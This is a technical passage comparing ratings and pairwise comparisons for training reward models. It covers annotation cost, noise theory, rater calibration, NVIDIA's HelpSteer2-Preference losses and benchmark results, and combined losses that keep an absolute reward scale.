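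On the robot tasks, with 700 labels, learning from comparisons worked much better than regression on the rewards. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards varied a lot in size, which makes regression hard. On the Atari games, with 5,500 labels, the two methods performed significantly differently, but neither was consistently better. The team had clipped the Atari rewards, so the network in effect predicted only their sign. Regression can therefore do badly even with perfect labels if their scale varies widely. A fixed scale from 0 to 4 avoids that particular problem.

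Rater errors can still make training fail. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier project that tried to improve a shopping site's translations using 148,000 star ratings from its users, covering about 70,000 product titles. Training on them failed, and the researchers suspected the ratings were too unreliable to learn from.

### Time and price per label

On short tasks, comparing items is usually faster than rating them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each, 100 workers answered the same questions, either by giving a number or by choosing the larger of two. Comparing was faster in all seven. The median time for estimating distances between cities was 84 seconds with comparisons and 305 with numbers, and for rating advertising taglines it was 251 and 342. These times are for a whole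 task, and one comparison covers two items, so the time saved per label is smaller than these figures suggest. Workers earned 20 cents each in either format, so comparisons did not save the researchers money.

Annotators spend most of their time reading when chatbot responses are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they needed 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult question. Marking the good and bad passages as well raised this to only 455 seconds. People judged Christiano and colleagues' clips in three to five seconds, and the team estimated that the labor for 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At 419 seconds each, the same number of comparisons would take about 580 hours and cost about $4,200 at that wage.

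If raters spend most of their time reading, a rating should take about half as long as a comparison, because the rater reads one response instead of two. There is little direct evidence on this. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption fit an image, and comparisons were not significantly faster. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports 45 seconds per example for a choice between two options and 53 seconds for a five-point scale, but each format had only five annotators and the paper was promoting a third format.

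Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking every error, but marking errors is much more work than giving one number from 0 to 4.

Annotators can also say how much better one response is than another, which takes little extra time. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. Annotators reported informally that this took 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing the better response. Someone might offer $1 to replace a response with a slightly better one and $20 to replace dangerous medical advice with sound advice, although nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model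 trained on the choices alone. The test somewhat favors the first model, because it was trained on the same kind of label that the test uses.

These amounts determine the unit but not each prompt's offset, because each amount measures only the gap between two responses to the same prompt.

### When comparisons beat ratings in theory

Ratings can be less accurate than direct comparisons, even though any two ratings can be turned into a comparison but not the other way round. Shah and colleagues converted their workers' numerical answers into comparisons. For distances between cities, 46% of the converted comparisons were wrong, against 17% of those the workers made directly. Direct comparisons had a lower error rate in all seven experiments, so people evidently don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. The difference was small for taglines, however, at 29% against 31%.

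A comparison still carries less information than an equally accurate rating. To weigh the two, Shah and colleagues assume that every item i has a quality wᵢ. A rating is wᵢ plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison of i with j shows only whether wᵢ − wⱼ plus noise with standard deviation σ_o is positive. With n labels spread evenly over d items, they study the squared error per item of the best possible estimation method in the worst case:

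ratings: d σ_c² / n

comparisons: between 0.0008 κ d σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) d σ_o² / n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the largest absolute value an item's quality can have. The factor d/n cancels, so collecting more labels doesn't change which format is better. Comparisons are sure to be better if σ_c is more than √5/κ times σ_o. Since κ is always below 1/4, ratings must be at least nine times as noisy as comparisons for this to hold. Ratings are sure to be better if σ_c is less than √(0.0008κ) times σ_o, which is below 1.5% of the comparison noise. Between these limits, the theorem doesn't determine which format is better. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a small sample in both formats, on items with known answers, to see how noisy each one is.

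A direct calculation for a single pair of responses gives a more useful threshold. Suppose A1 and A2 are one rating point apart, one point equals one logit, and the Bradley–Terry model holds. With N comparisons, the estimated gap has a variance of about 1/(N × 0.73 × 0.27), or 5.1/N. With N ratings, half for each response, the variance is 4σ_c²/N. Ratings measure the gap more precisely if their noise, σ_c, is below about 1.1 points. But N comparisons require reading 2N responses, so if reading is the main cost, the same budget buys 2N ratings and the threshold rises to about 1.6 points.

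These calculations concern differences in quality, which is where comparisons do best. Shah and colleagues set the qualities to sum to zero, as leaderboards do. They also need the comparisons to link all items, directly or through other items, and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) requires the same. Ordinary preference data don't meet this condition, because no comparison links responses to prompt A with responses to prompt B. Even very noisy ratings therefore measure the difference in quality between the two sets of responses better than any number of such comparisons.

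In its own experiments, the team estimated the true answers from five randomly chosen workers per format. It then rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, which gave comparisons an anchor they would otherwise lack. With this rescaling, comparisons had about half the squared error of ratings for city distances (0.168 against 0.330). For counting spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, ratings were marginally better (0.350 against 0.358).

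### When one rater scores a point high

Random rating errors average out with more ratings, but a rater's habits may not. Suppose an accurate rater gives prompt A's two responses a 4 and a 3, and a generous rater, who adds a point to everything, gives prompt B's responses, B1 and B2, a 2 and a 1. Regression fits these ratings exactly, so the gaps within each prompt are right, but prompt B gets a false offset of one point. A filter that keeps responses rated 2 or higher would keep B1, which should have been rated 1. Comparing B1 with B2 would have canceled out the rater's habit, because the extra point applies to both.

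Differences in raters' strictness do less damage if a project assigns raters to prompts at random, because strict and generous habits then partly cancel across many similar prompts. Using several raters per prompt also helps. If raters' habits differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, averaging three raters leaves an error of about 0.3 points in the prompt's level. But if one generous specialist rates all the medical prompts, the network can learn to score medical answers a point too high, and more ratings from the same person only reinforce the mistake.

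The usual fix is to estimate an offset for each rater, treating a rating as the response's quality plus the rater's offset plus noise. This can't work if the two raters have scored no responses in common, because raising prompt B's qualities by a point and lowering the generous rater's offset by a point would fit the ratings equally well. If the generous rater also scores A2 and gives it a 4, we can compare that with the accurate rater's 3 and see that their offsets differ by one point. Subtracting that point from the generous rater's scores for B1 and B2 gives the 1 and 0 they deserve. The average offset across all raters still has to be set by convention, because raising every offset and lowering every quality by the same amount leaves the predicted ratings unchanged.

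Standardizing each rater's scores seems simpler but can destroy the anchor. Without overlap, the accurate rater's average is 3.5 and the generous rater's is 1.5, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Response | Deserved rating | Collected rating | Standardized per rater | Corrected using overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A2 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| B1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

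Standardizing removes the generous rater's extra point, but also all the evidence that prompt A's responses are better. Kreutzer and colleagues could reasonably standardize because their raters judged the same translations, so a different average could only reflect a different rating habit. Standardizing when raters see different prompts assumes that every rater's prompts received equally good responses.

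Song and colleagues had the same three annotators judge every translation of a document. This keeps comparisons between translation systems fair, since a strict annotator is equally strict with all of them, but it doesn't make scores comparable between documents judged by different people. One Chinese-to-English annotator marked far more errors than the others and was such an outlier, even with standardization, that the team excluded every segment this person had judged, cutting the data from 377 segments to 220.

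Correcting for differences between raters requires many responses that both have rated. If the random noise in each rating has a standard deviation of one point, a single shared response measures the difference between two raters with a standard error of 1.4 points, which is larger than the generous rater's offset in the example. Fifty shared responses reduce the error to 0.2. Offsets also fail at the top of the scale, where the generous rater would give both A1 and A2 a 4 and no constant could restore the difference between them.

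### What badly calibrated ratings can still show

Raters may differ by more than an added constant. One may score everything near the middle of the scale while another gives only extreme scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, cite John Langford, program chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who found normalizing reviewers' scores "significantly harmful". They prove that even when the distortions are unknown, scores contain usable information beyond each rater's ranking, though many researchers conclude that only the ranking is worth keeping.

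Suppose two raters are each randomly assigned one of two responses to score, and we want to know which response is better. Each rater may distort the scale in any way, as long as they would score a better response higher. For example, a strict rater might give response A2 a 1 and response B1 a 0, while a lenient rater would give them a 4 and a 2. Because each rater scores only one response, neither ranks the two, so someone relying on rankings can only guess.

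Always choosing the response with the higher score does no better. If the strict rater gets A2 and the lenient one gets B1, the scores are 1 and 2, and the rule wrongly picks B1. If the raters swap, the scores are 4 and 0, and it correctly picks A2. The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right half of the time. Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule beats guessing under every possible distortion.

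Their solution is to choose at random, favoring the higher-scored response more strongly when the scores are further apart. If the scores differ by g, the estimator picks the higher-scored response with probability (1 + w(g))/2, where w is any increasing function that starts from at least 0 and stays below 1, such as g/(1 + g). In the first assignment, g is 1, so it picks B1 with probability 75% and is right 25% of the time. In the second, g is 4, so it picks A2 with probability 90% and is right 90% of the time. Averaged over the two assignments, it is right 57.5% of the time.

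This works because A2's leads over B1 in the two assignments must add up to a positive number. Here the leads are −1 and 4, which sum to 3. That sum equals the strict rater's gap between the two responses plus the lenient rater's gap (1 + 2), and both gaps are positive because each rater scores A2 higher. So if the better response scores lower in one assignment, it must lead by more in the other, where the estimator is more confident. With more items, the same method improves on the best estimator that uses only rankings, provided each rater scores two items and all true orders are equally likely.

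The estimator improves only slightly on guessing, and it makes avoidable errors when raters are accurate. In a simulation with two items whose quality lay between 0 and 1, it made 25% fewer errors than guessing when both raters were accurate, and 9% fewer when one rater added a full point. Always choosing the item with the higher score makes no errors in the first case but does no better than guessing in the second. Wang and Shah also prove that if each rater scores only one item, comparing average scores can't guarantee an improvement over guessing, however many raters there are. Regression on ratings is a form of averaging, so its anchor depends on raters having similar habits, on random assignment spreading their differences evenly, or on raters scoring enough of the same responses to measure those differences.

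## HelpSteer2-Preference: the same responses rated and compared

Most datasets contain either ratings or comparisons, so reward models trained on different kinds of label have usually also seen different prompts and responses. Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset provided both kinds of label. They rated the two responses to each prompt and recorded which one they preferred and how strongly. In October 2024, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues released these preferences with *HelpSteer2-Preference* and used them to compare regression with pairwise training on the same responses. They then combined the two methods, and the resulting model led the RewardBench leaderboard, but its scores were no longer on the 0-to-4 scale of the ratings.

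### Rating first, then choosing

After rating both responses, annotators chose one of the seven options that HelpSteer3 later reused: six levels of preference and "neither response is valid", which was for responses so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The team did not offer a tie option because it wanted annotators to look for small differences.

The team filtered the preferences the same way it had filtered the ratings. For each pair, it kept the three preferences that agreed best, and it dropped about 10% of the pairs because the preferences were too spread out. It then rounded the average of the three to a whole number between −3 and 3 and dropped another 22% of the pairs, whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

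Annotators' stated preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but the two measurements are not independent because each annotator chose a preference right after rating both responses.

When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The team takes this as evidence that comparisons can separate responses that a five-point scale leaves tied. But some of these preferences may reflect only length, because the guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter answer if two responses were otherwise equal.

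### What filtering does to agreement

The team measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's κ, which counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raw preferences had a κ of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar preferences and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and then dropping pairs whose preferences averaged zero raised it to 0.878. The helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 had a κ of 0.791.

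The raw figure better measures how much people agree, because the filters remove disagreement by design, as they did with the ratings. For example, a pair with preferences of 3, 3, 2, −1 and −2 is labeled "much better", although two of the five people preferred the other response.

Dropping the pairs that averaged zero raises κ in another way. κ compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which is larger when most labels lie far from the middle of the scale. HelpSteer2's ratings went through a similar outlier filter, but the team kept the middling ones. The fairer comparison is therefore 0.843 against 0.791, a smaller advantage for preferences than using 0.878 would give.

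Filtering produced better training data. The team's combined method scored 93.7 on RewardBench with both filters, 92.7 without the limit on spread, and 92.3 when it also used every annotation instead of the best three.

### Three losses for graded preferences

Let Δ = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) be the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and let m be the stated strength: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. The team compared three losses:

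- plain Bradley–Terry: −log σ(Δ)
- margin Bradley–Terry: −log σ(Δ − m)
- scaled Bradley–Terry: −m log σ(Δ)

The plain loss ignores preference strength. The margin loss, which Meta had tried for its Llama 2 models, subtracts the strength from the gap between the two scores. A "much better" pair has a strength of 3, so it needs a gap of 3 to get the loss it would get at a gap of 0 under the plain loss. HelpSteer2-Preference introduced the scaled loss, which multiplies the plain loss by the strength. This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data.

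| Predicted gap Δ | Stated strength m | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The network ranks the two responses correctly in the second row, though with too small a gap, and incorrectly in the third. The margin loss is 2.13 in both rows, and the team argues that such a high loss on correct predictions can push the network away from them. The scaled loss is low for correct predictions and high for serious mistakes. The team also expects it to tolerate labeling errors better, because people make more mistakes on slight preferences, which get the least weight.

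The two modified losses also change the unit of the rewards. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer A1 to A2 and everyone calls the difference slight. With unlimited labels, the plain loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1 logit. The scaled loss is lowest at the same gap because every weight is 1. The margin loss is lowest at a gap of 1.65, which under the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to 84% of annotators preferring A1.

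If the people who prefer A1 say "better" while those who prefer A2 say "slightly better", the scaled loss counts the first group twice, and the reward gap that minimizes it rises to 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. So neither modified loss keeps the reward gap equal to the log-odds of a preference. In the real data, each pair has only one averaged label, so the gaps also depend on how the network generalizes.

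All three losses contain the rewards only through Δ, so knowing the strength of a preference does nothing to fix the prompt offset.

### The RewardBench results

The team trained every model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and reported accuracy on RewardBench. It trained the pairwise models twice, once from that language model and once from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

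| Training | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Scaled, with extrapolated weights | – | 94.1 |

Regression and the scaled loss scored almost the same, at 93.0 and 92.7. The team concludes that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them, including the strength of preferences. Predicting only helpfulness also did slightly better than predicting all five HelpSteer2 attributes, which scored 92.4.

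Combining the two kinds of label worked best, scoring 93.7. When the team repeated the pairwise stage with comparisons derived from the ratings instead of the annotators' own preferences, the model scored 92.9, no better than regression alone. The gain therefore apparently came from information that the ratings lacked.

The final step was weight extrapolation, which moves the network's weights further in the direction they changed between the regression model and the fine-tuned model. To decide how far, the team tried factors from 1.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, found 1.6 best, then searched around it in steps of 0.01 and settled on 1.52.

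The paper doesn't say what data the team used to choose this factor. The team did use RewardBench scores to choose among the saved versions of each model, so it may well have used them here too, in which case 94.1 is not an independent test result. The search also looks noisy, because the coarse round found 1.6 better than 1.5, yet the fine round settled on 1.52. Without the extra 0.4 points, the model would have scored just below the previous leader, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored 93.8.

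After publication, the maintainer of RewardBench found 42 prompts in the training data that shared a seven-word sequence with a benchmark prompt. Many shared only a common opening phrase. Retraining without the 42 prompts lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3. A difference of this size is roughly a dozen of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs, so the table is better evidence that combining labels helps than it is for any exact ranking of the losses.

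### How the model lost its scale

The regression model predicted ratings, and its scores typically stayed between 0 and 4. The best model, whose training started from the regression model, gave the responses in RewardBench scores between −33.5 and 2.65, a range about nine times as wide as the rating scale. Adding a constant to every score cannot explain this difference, because it would not widen the range.

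The pairwise stage has no term that anchors the scores. In the running example, the regression model gives A1, A2, B1 and B2 the scores 4, 3, 1 and 0. If fine-tuning moved them to −12, −13, 1 and 0, all three pairwise losses would stay the same, but a filter that keeps responses with rewards above 2 would then reject both good answers. Such shifts can happen because all prompts share the network's weights.

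The gaps can also grow, because with a single label for each pair, the plain and scaled losses keep falling as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. Extrapolation then enlarges whatever change fine-tuning made. The team published the range only for the extrapolated model, so it is unclear how much each stage contributed.

The team adds that a response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one, and concludes that a score alone isn't enough to tell whether a response is good. The conclusion is right, but this observation only weakly supports it. Even perfectly anchored scores would show the same pattern, because whether a response is preferred depends on what it is compared with, so a response rated 3 loses to a 4 and beats a 2.

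NVIDIA's model card *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* (2024) states that a higher score means a better response only when both responses answer the same prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data, where a developer may want an absolute cutoff, and pairwise models for RLHF, where accuracy matters most.

Losing the absolute scale did not hurt the team's RLHF run, because the REINFORCE algorithm sampled four responses to each prompt and compared each one's reward with those of the other three. The run raised Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 55.7 to 85.0.

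Reversing the order, so that pairwise training comes first and regression second, should restore the anchor because training would then end with squared error against ratings. The team's test of this scored 92.2 on RewardBench, below the 93.0 of regression alone. The team attributes the lower score to starting regression from the pairwise model's scores, which can be far from the ratings. If that model scores a response at −15 and its rating is 3, the squared error starts at 324, whereas a prediction between 0 and 4 can have a squared error of at most 16. Training on both losses at once avoids choosing an order.

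### Why a stated strength carries no level

A preference strength describes how far apart two responses are in quality but implies little about how good either one is. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators were to choose "better" when one response was clearly superior but the other was still appropriate, and also when the superior response was misleading or missed some instructions and the other was wrong or ignored them all. A reward model receives the label 2 in both cases, so the label doesn't distinguish a pair of usable answers from a pair with none.

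In the dataset used in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, each response has a quality label of good, normal or bad. For one of its baselines, the paper converts these labels into preference strengths, which serve as weights in the scaled loss: 1 for two responses with the same label, 3 for neighboring labels and 10 for a good response against a bad one. The conversion removes the quality levels, since two good responses get the same weight as two bad ones.

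*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* took the values 1, 3 and 10 from INF-ORM, a December 2024 reward model whose developers used GPT-4o to rate the strength of each preference. NVIDIA had used 1, 2 and 3. Both scales are conventions, since no annotator said that "much better" counts three or ten times as much as "slightly better".

Stated preference strengths could in principle help determine the unit, but ordinary datasets rarely have the structure this requires. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, study a model in which each comparison has the score (Δ − τm)/q, where τm is a known margin that depends on the stated strength and q is an unknown noise scale for the prompt. Without margins, the unit stays undetermined, as with ordinary comparisons. They prove exactly when known margins determine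 it.

Suppose τ is 1 and three responses to one prompt, P, Q and R, have margins of 1 for P over Q, 1 for Q over R and 2 for P over R. The values 2, 1 and 0 for P, Q and R fit these margins, so changes in the three rewards can offset any change in q, and q stays undetermined. If the margin for P over R is 1 instead, no set of values fits. Adding the scores for the first two pairs and subtracting the score for the third then cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q, which determines q. The margins therefore fix the unit only when no set of values fits them.

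A single comparison per prompt cannot do this. Khorasani and colleagues train on data from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which most prompts have only one pair of responses. The theorem also assumes that the comparison scores are known, but annotators supply only labels. Even when the condition holds, it fixes the unit but not the offset.

### The discarded "neither valid" marks

"Neither response is valid" was the only option that described a level of quality. In the guidelines' example, the prompt asks for the time in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco, and the two answers are 8 p.m. and 10 p.m. Both are wrong, and an annotator who chooses this option reports that neither is acceptable, regardless of which is closer to the correct time.

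Wang and colleagues excluded these marks from the training data. A pairwise loss could make little use of them because it needs a winner. But the marks could have served as an anchor in a loss that scores each response separately. If annotators had marked both B1 and B2 invalid, an extra loss term could have penalized any reward above a fixed threshold, such as 2. That term would have penalized reward model 2 from the first section, which gave the two useless responses 6 and 5.

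Such marks would be a weak anchor on their own. They only cap the rewards for prompts with only bad answers, so B1 and B2 could still score 1 and 0 or −20 and −21, and they provide no direct evidence about prompt A. They are also fairly rare. Fewer than 10% of the tasks had under three usable annotations, even counting tasks that annotators skipped.

In this dataset the ratings contain the same information in more detail, since annotators rated both responses before marking them. A project that collects only preferences has no ratings to fall back on. If it discards the invalid pairs, its reward model never trains on prompts where every answer fails, although users will give the model such prompts.

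### What later tests found

RewardBench overstated the accuracy of the 2024 model. In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper of May 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that the model reached only 70.7% on RM-Bench and 66.9% on JudgeBench. On RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the better response is also longer or more heavily formatted, it was right 92.2% of the time. On the hard pairs, where the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted, it was right 48.0% of the time, slightly below chance, so much of its apparent accuracy came from style.

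The labels remained more competitive. When the team trained the newer Llama 3.3 70B on the HelpSteer2 preferences with the scaled loss, the model scored 77.3% and 68.6% on the same two benchmarks. The best models trained on HelpSteer3 scored about five points higher on each.

The advantage of the scaled loss over the margin loss has proved less general. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller language models (7 or 8 billion parameters) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six combinations of model and dataset on RewardBench, but in only two of the six on RM-Bench.

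The paper argues that neither loss is based on a model of how people choose a preference strength, and that developers have to set the margins or weights by hand. It proposes ordinal regression, in which the network learns thresholds along with the rewards. The probability that an annotator's label is at or below level k is σ(ζ_k − Δ), where ζ_k is the upper threshold of that level and Δ is the reward gap. For example, when Δ falls between the lower and upper thresholds of "slightly better", that is the most likely label. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in seven of the twelve comparisons across the two benchmarks.

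Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that this method needs a convention to set the scale of its rewards and thresholds. If every training pair already falls between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so training has no finite best solution. They add a penalty on the squared size of the thresholds, which favors small values and so keeps the scale from growing without limit, but adds no information about quality.

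Learned thresholds helped to predict preference strengths. On 448 held-out pairs, the new model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. A model trained with the scaled loss, with thresholds fitted afterward, did so 10.9% and 37.1% of the time. Its exact-match rate is below the 14% expected from guessing at random among seven levels, so the fitting may have gone wrong. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a scaled-loss model's score gaps as measurements of how much better a response is.

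The researchers then shifted the training labels by one level, and the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, against 0.84 with the original labels. They attribute this to the thresholds, which can move along with the labels. But the thresholds apply only to score gaps, so even this model does not fix the prompt offsets.

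## Training one network on ratings and comparisons together

When NVIDIA trained a model in two stages, it lost the rating scale if the comparisons came last and some accuracy if they came first. Whether minimizing both losses at once anchors the scores depends on whether the ratings and the comparisons train the same output of the network.

### The midpoint and the gap

Take a network with one output, and two responses to the same prompt with rewards r₁ and r₂ and ratings a₁ and a₂. If an annotator preferred the first response, the combined loss for the pair is

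L = −log σ(r₁ − r₂) + λ[ (r₁ − a₁)² + (r₂ − a₂)² ],

where λ sets how much the ratings count. Writing m for the midpoint (r₁ + r₂)/2 and d for the gap r₁ − r₂ separates the two effects:

L = −log σ(d) + 2λ( m − (a₁ + a₂)/2 )² + (λ/2)( d − (a₁ − a₂) )².

Only the middle term contains m, and it is smallest when the midpoint equals the mean of the two ratings. This holds for any λ above 0, so even lightly weighted ratings fix the prompt offset. The gap appears in the other two terms, and setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

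σ(−d) = λ( d − (a₁ − a₂) ).

The left side is always positive, so d is always larger than the difference between the ratings. Suppose A1 and A2 have ratings of 4 and 3, one annotator prefers A1, and λ = 0.1. Then d is about 2.1, and the rewards are 4.55 and 2.45. Their midpoint is still 3.5, but a difference of one rating point has become a difference of 2.1 in reward. The table shows how this depends on λ when the annotator also prefers B1 to B2, which have ratings of 1 and 0.

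| λ | Gap | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 4.11 | 2.89 | 1.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 4.55 | 2.45 | 1.55 | −0.55 |
| 0.01 | 3.62 | 5.31 | 1.69 | 2.31 | −1.31 |

At λ = 0.01, a filter with a reward threshold of 2 keeps the poor B1 and rejects the good A2, although the midpoint of each pair is exactly right. The two midpoints are 3 points apart, so B1 scores higher than A2 when the gap within each pair exceeds 3, which happens when λ is below about 0.024.

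If ratings are normally distributed around the true quality with standard deviation σ_c, the maximum likelihood choice of λ is 1/(2σ_c²). A λ of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.2 points, more than half the width of a scale from 0 to 4. A standard deviation of one point gives λ = 0.5.

With a very small λ, the midpoint may also not reach its target before training ends. If the rewards were independent parameters, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η would multiply the midpoint's error by 1 − 2λη. When λ is small, this error shrinks slowly, and the pairwise loss doesn't reduce it.

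### Keeping the unit

The stretched gap comes from the label, which treats A1 as certain to win. If a share p of annotators preferred A1, a developer can use that share as a soft label and replace the pairwise term with −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). The best gap then satisfies

p − σ(d) = λ( d − (a₁ − a₂) ).

When p = 73% and the ratings are one point apart, both sides are zero at d = 1 for every λ, and the rewards are 4 and 3.

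Projects with one label per pair can get much the same result if the network generalizes well. Across many pairs like A1 and A2, about 27% of the labels will favor the worse response, and a network that can't memorize individual pairs will learn the average. A network that memorizes them will fit each label too closely. For example, if the only annotator prefers A2 and λ is 0.1, the best gap is −1.24, so A2 scores higher than A1 despite its lower rating.

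Majority votes introduce an error that generalization can't remove. If each annotator prefers A1 with probability 73%, a majority of three annotators will prefer it 82% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.5 logits instead of 1. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 preferences also combine three annotations into one label.

With soft labels, one rating per prompt is enough to set the level. If annotators rate only A1, the rating puts it at 4 and the comparison puts A2 one point lower, at 3. However, any error in that rating shifts both scores by the full amount. With a hard label the method fails, because no term in the loss stops A2's score from falling without limit.

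Soft labels don't help if one rating point isn't worth one logit. The less careful annotators in the first section preferred A1 only 62% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5 logits, while the ratings put the gap at 1 point. With λ = 0.1 the two losses settle on a gap of 0.65, which is wrong on both scales. The remedy is a conversion factor k, the number of logits per rating point, which all pairs share and training adjusts. The pairwise term becomes

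−p log σ(kd) − (1 − p) log σ(−kd).

At k = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 minimizes both losses, and the rewards stay in rating points. The data can determine k only because the ratings fix the scale of the rewards. With comparisons alone, doubling k and halving every reward would leave the loss unchanged.

### A common scale for image quality

Image quality researchers have long collected both ratings and comparisons, and they face the same missing offsets. Observers usually compare distorted versions of one picture, so the versions of each picture form a separate group, like the responses to one prompt. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, put both kinds of data on one scale, where a difference of 1 means 75% of observers choose the better image. They assume that a rating R corresponds to a quality of aR + b on this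 scale, and that ratings are c times as noisy as comparisons. They estimate a, b, c and the quality of every image together by maximum likelihood.

The estimated c replaces a hand-picked λ. Because b is a free constant, adding the same number to b and to every quality leaves the fit unchanged. The team therefore fixes the global constant by convention, for example by setting one image's quality to 0. Converting the final scores back into rating points would restore the zero point of the raters' scale.

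The straight-line conversion fit reasonably well. The correlation between the ratings and the scaled comparisons was 0.98 for 60 compressed videos and 0.90 for the image dataset TID2013. At the extreme end of the TID2013 scale, the comparisons showed stronger degradation than the ratings did.

Ratings also linked groups that no comparison connected. In a dataset of ages judged from photographs, the comparisons formed disconnected groups, so they couldn't produce a common scale. Ratings alone gave an error of 0.442, and ratings and comparisons together gave 0.388. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues then simulated three ways of using about 4,600 seconds of observer time. The error was 0.277 with ratings alone, 0.200 with comparisons that linked every image, and 0.207 with a mixture that had two disconnected groups and was missing a fifth of the ratings. This is encouraging, but two large groups are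 much easier to link than ten thousand prompts with two responses each.

The conversion doesn't carry over from one dataset to another. Ratings were 1.5 times as noisy as comparisons for the videos and 1.24 times for TID2013, but only 0.8 times for another image dataset, LIVE. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) therefore fits a separate a, b and c for each dataset. The relation can also vary within a dataset. *The relation between MOS and pairwise comparisons* found a strong linear relation between average ratings and scaled comparisons, but it differed from one video content to another. Adding comparisons between contents improved the relation. A reward model with a single k for poems, proofs and medical questions could have the same problem.

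Annotation is cheaper if comparisons are collected only for items that ratings can't separate. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) uses this design for light fields, which are images that also record the direction of the light. Viewers first graded each distorted version from 0 to −3 relative to the original, then compared only the pairs whose order the grades left unclear. The grades determine the order across levels, the comparisons refine the order within a level, and the original sets the zero of the scale. In HelpSteer2, 29% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, so this design would have needed comparisons only for those pairs.

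### Combined losses in search and advertising

The combined loss is older than RLHF. Companies that sell ads need scores that rank ads well, because only the top few appear. The scores must also give accurate click probabilities, because auction prices depend on them. *Click-through Prediction for Advertising in Twitter Timeline* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2015) trains a model on a weighted sum of a pointwise loss for predicting whether a user clicks on an ad and a pairwise loss on two ads that the same user saw together. It adapts the idea from D. Sculley, whose version picks either a single example, with probability α, or a pair at each training step.

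Most Twitter auctions placed at most one ad, so purely pairwise training would have wasted most of the data. The pointwise term could use those single ads, and it also removed the need for a separate step to convert scores into probabilities. A reward model with one output could learn in the same way from rated responses that aren't paired with another response.

Pairwise models can rank well and still be almost unusable as predictors. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained with different losses on Web30K, a public search dataset with 31,531 queries. A network trained with a pointwise loss had a ranking score of 0.463 (out of 1) and a log loss of 0.60, where lower is better. One trained with a listwise loss, which extends the pairwise loss to a whole list of results, ranked nearly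 as well at 0.458, but its log loss was 23.8. Predicting a 49% chance of relevance for every document would have given a log loss of 0.69.

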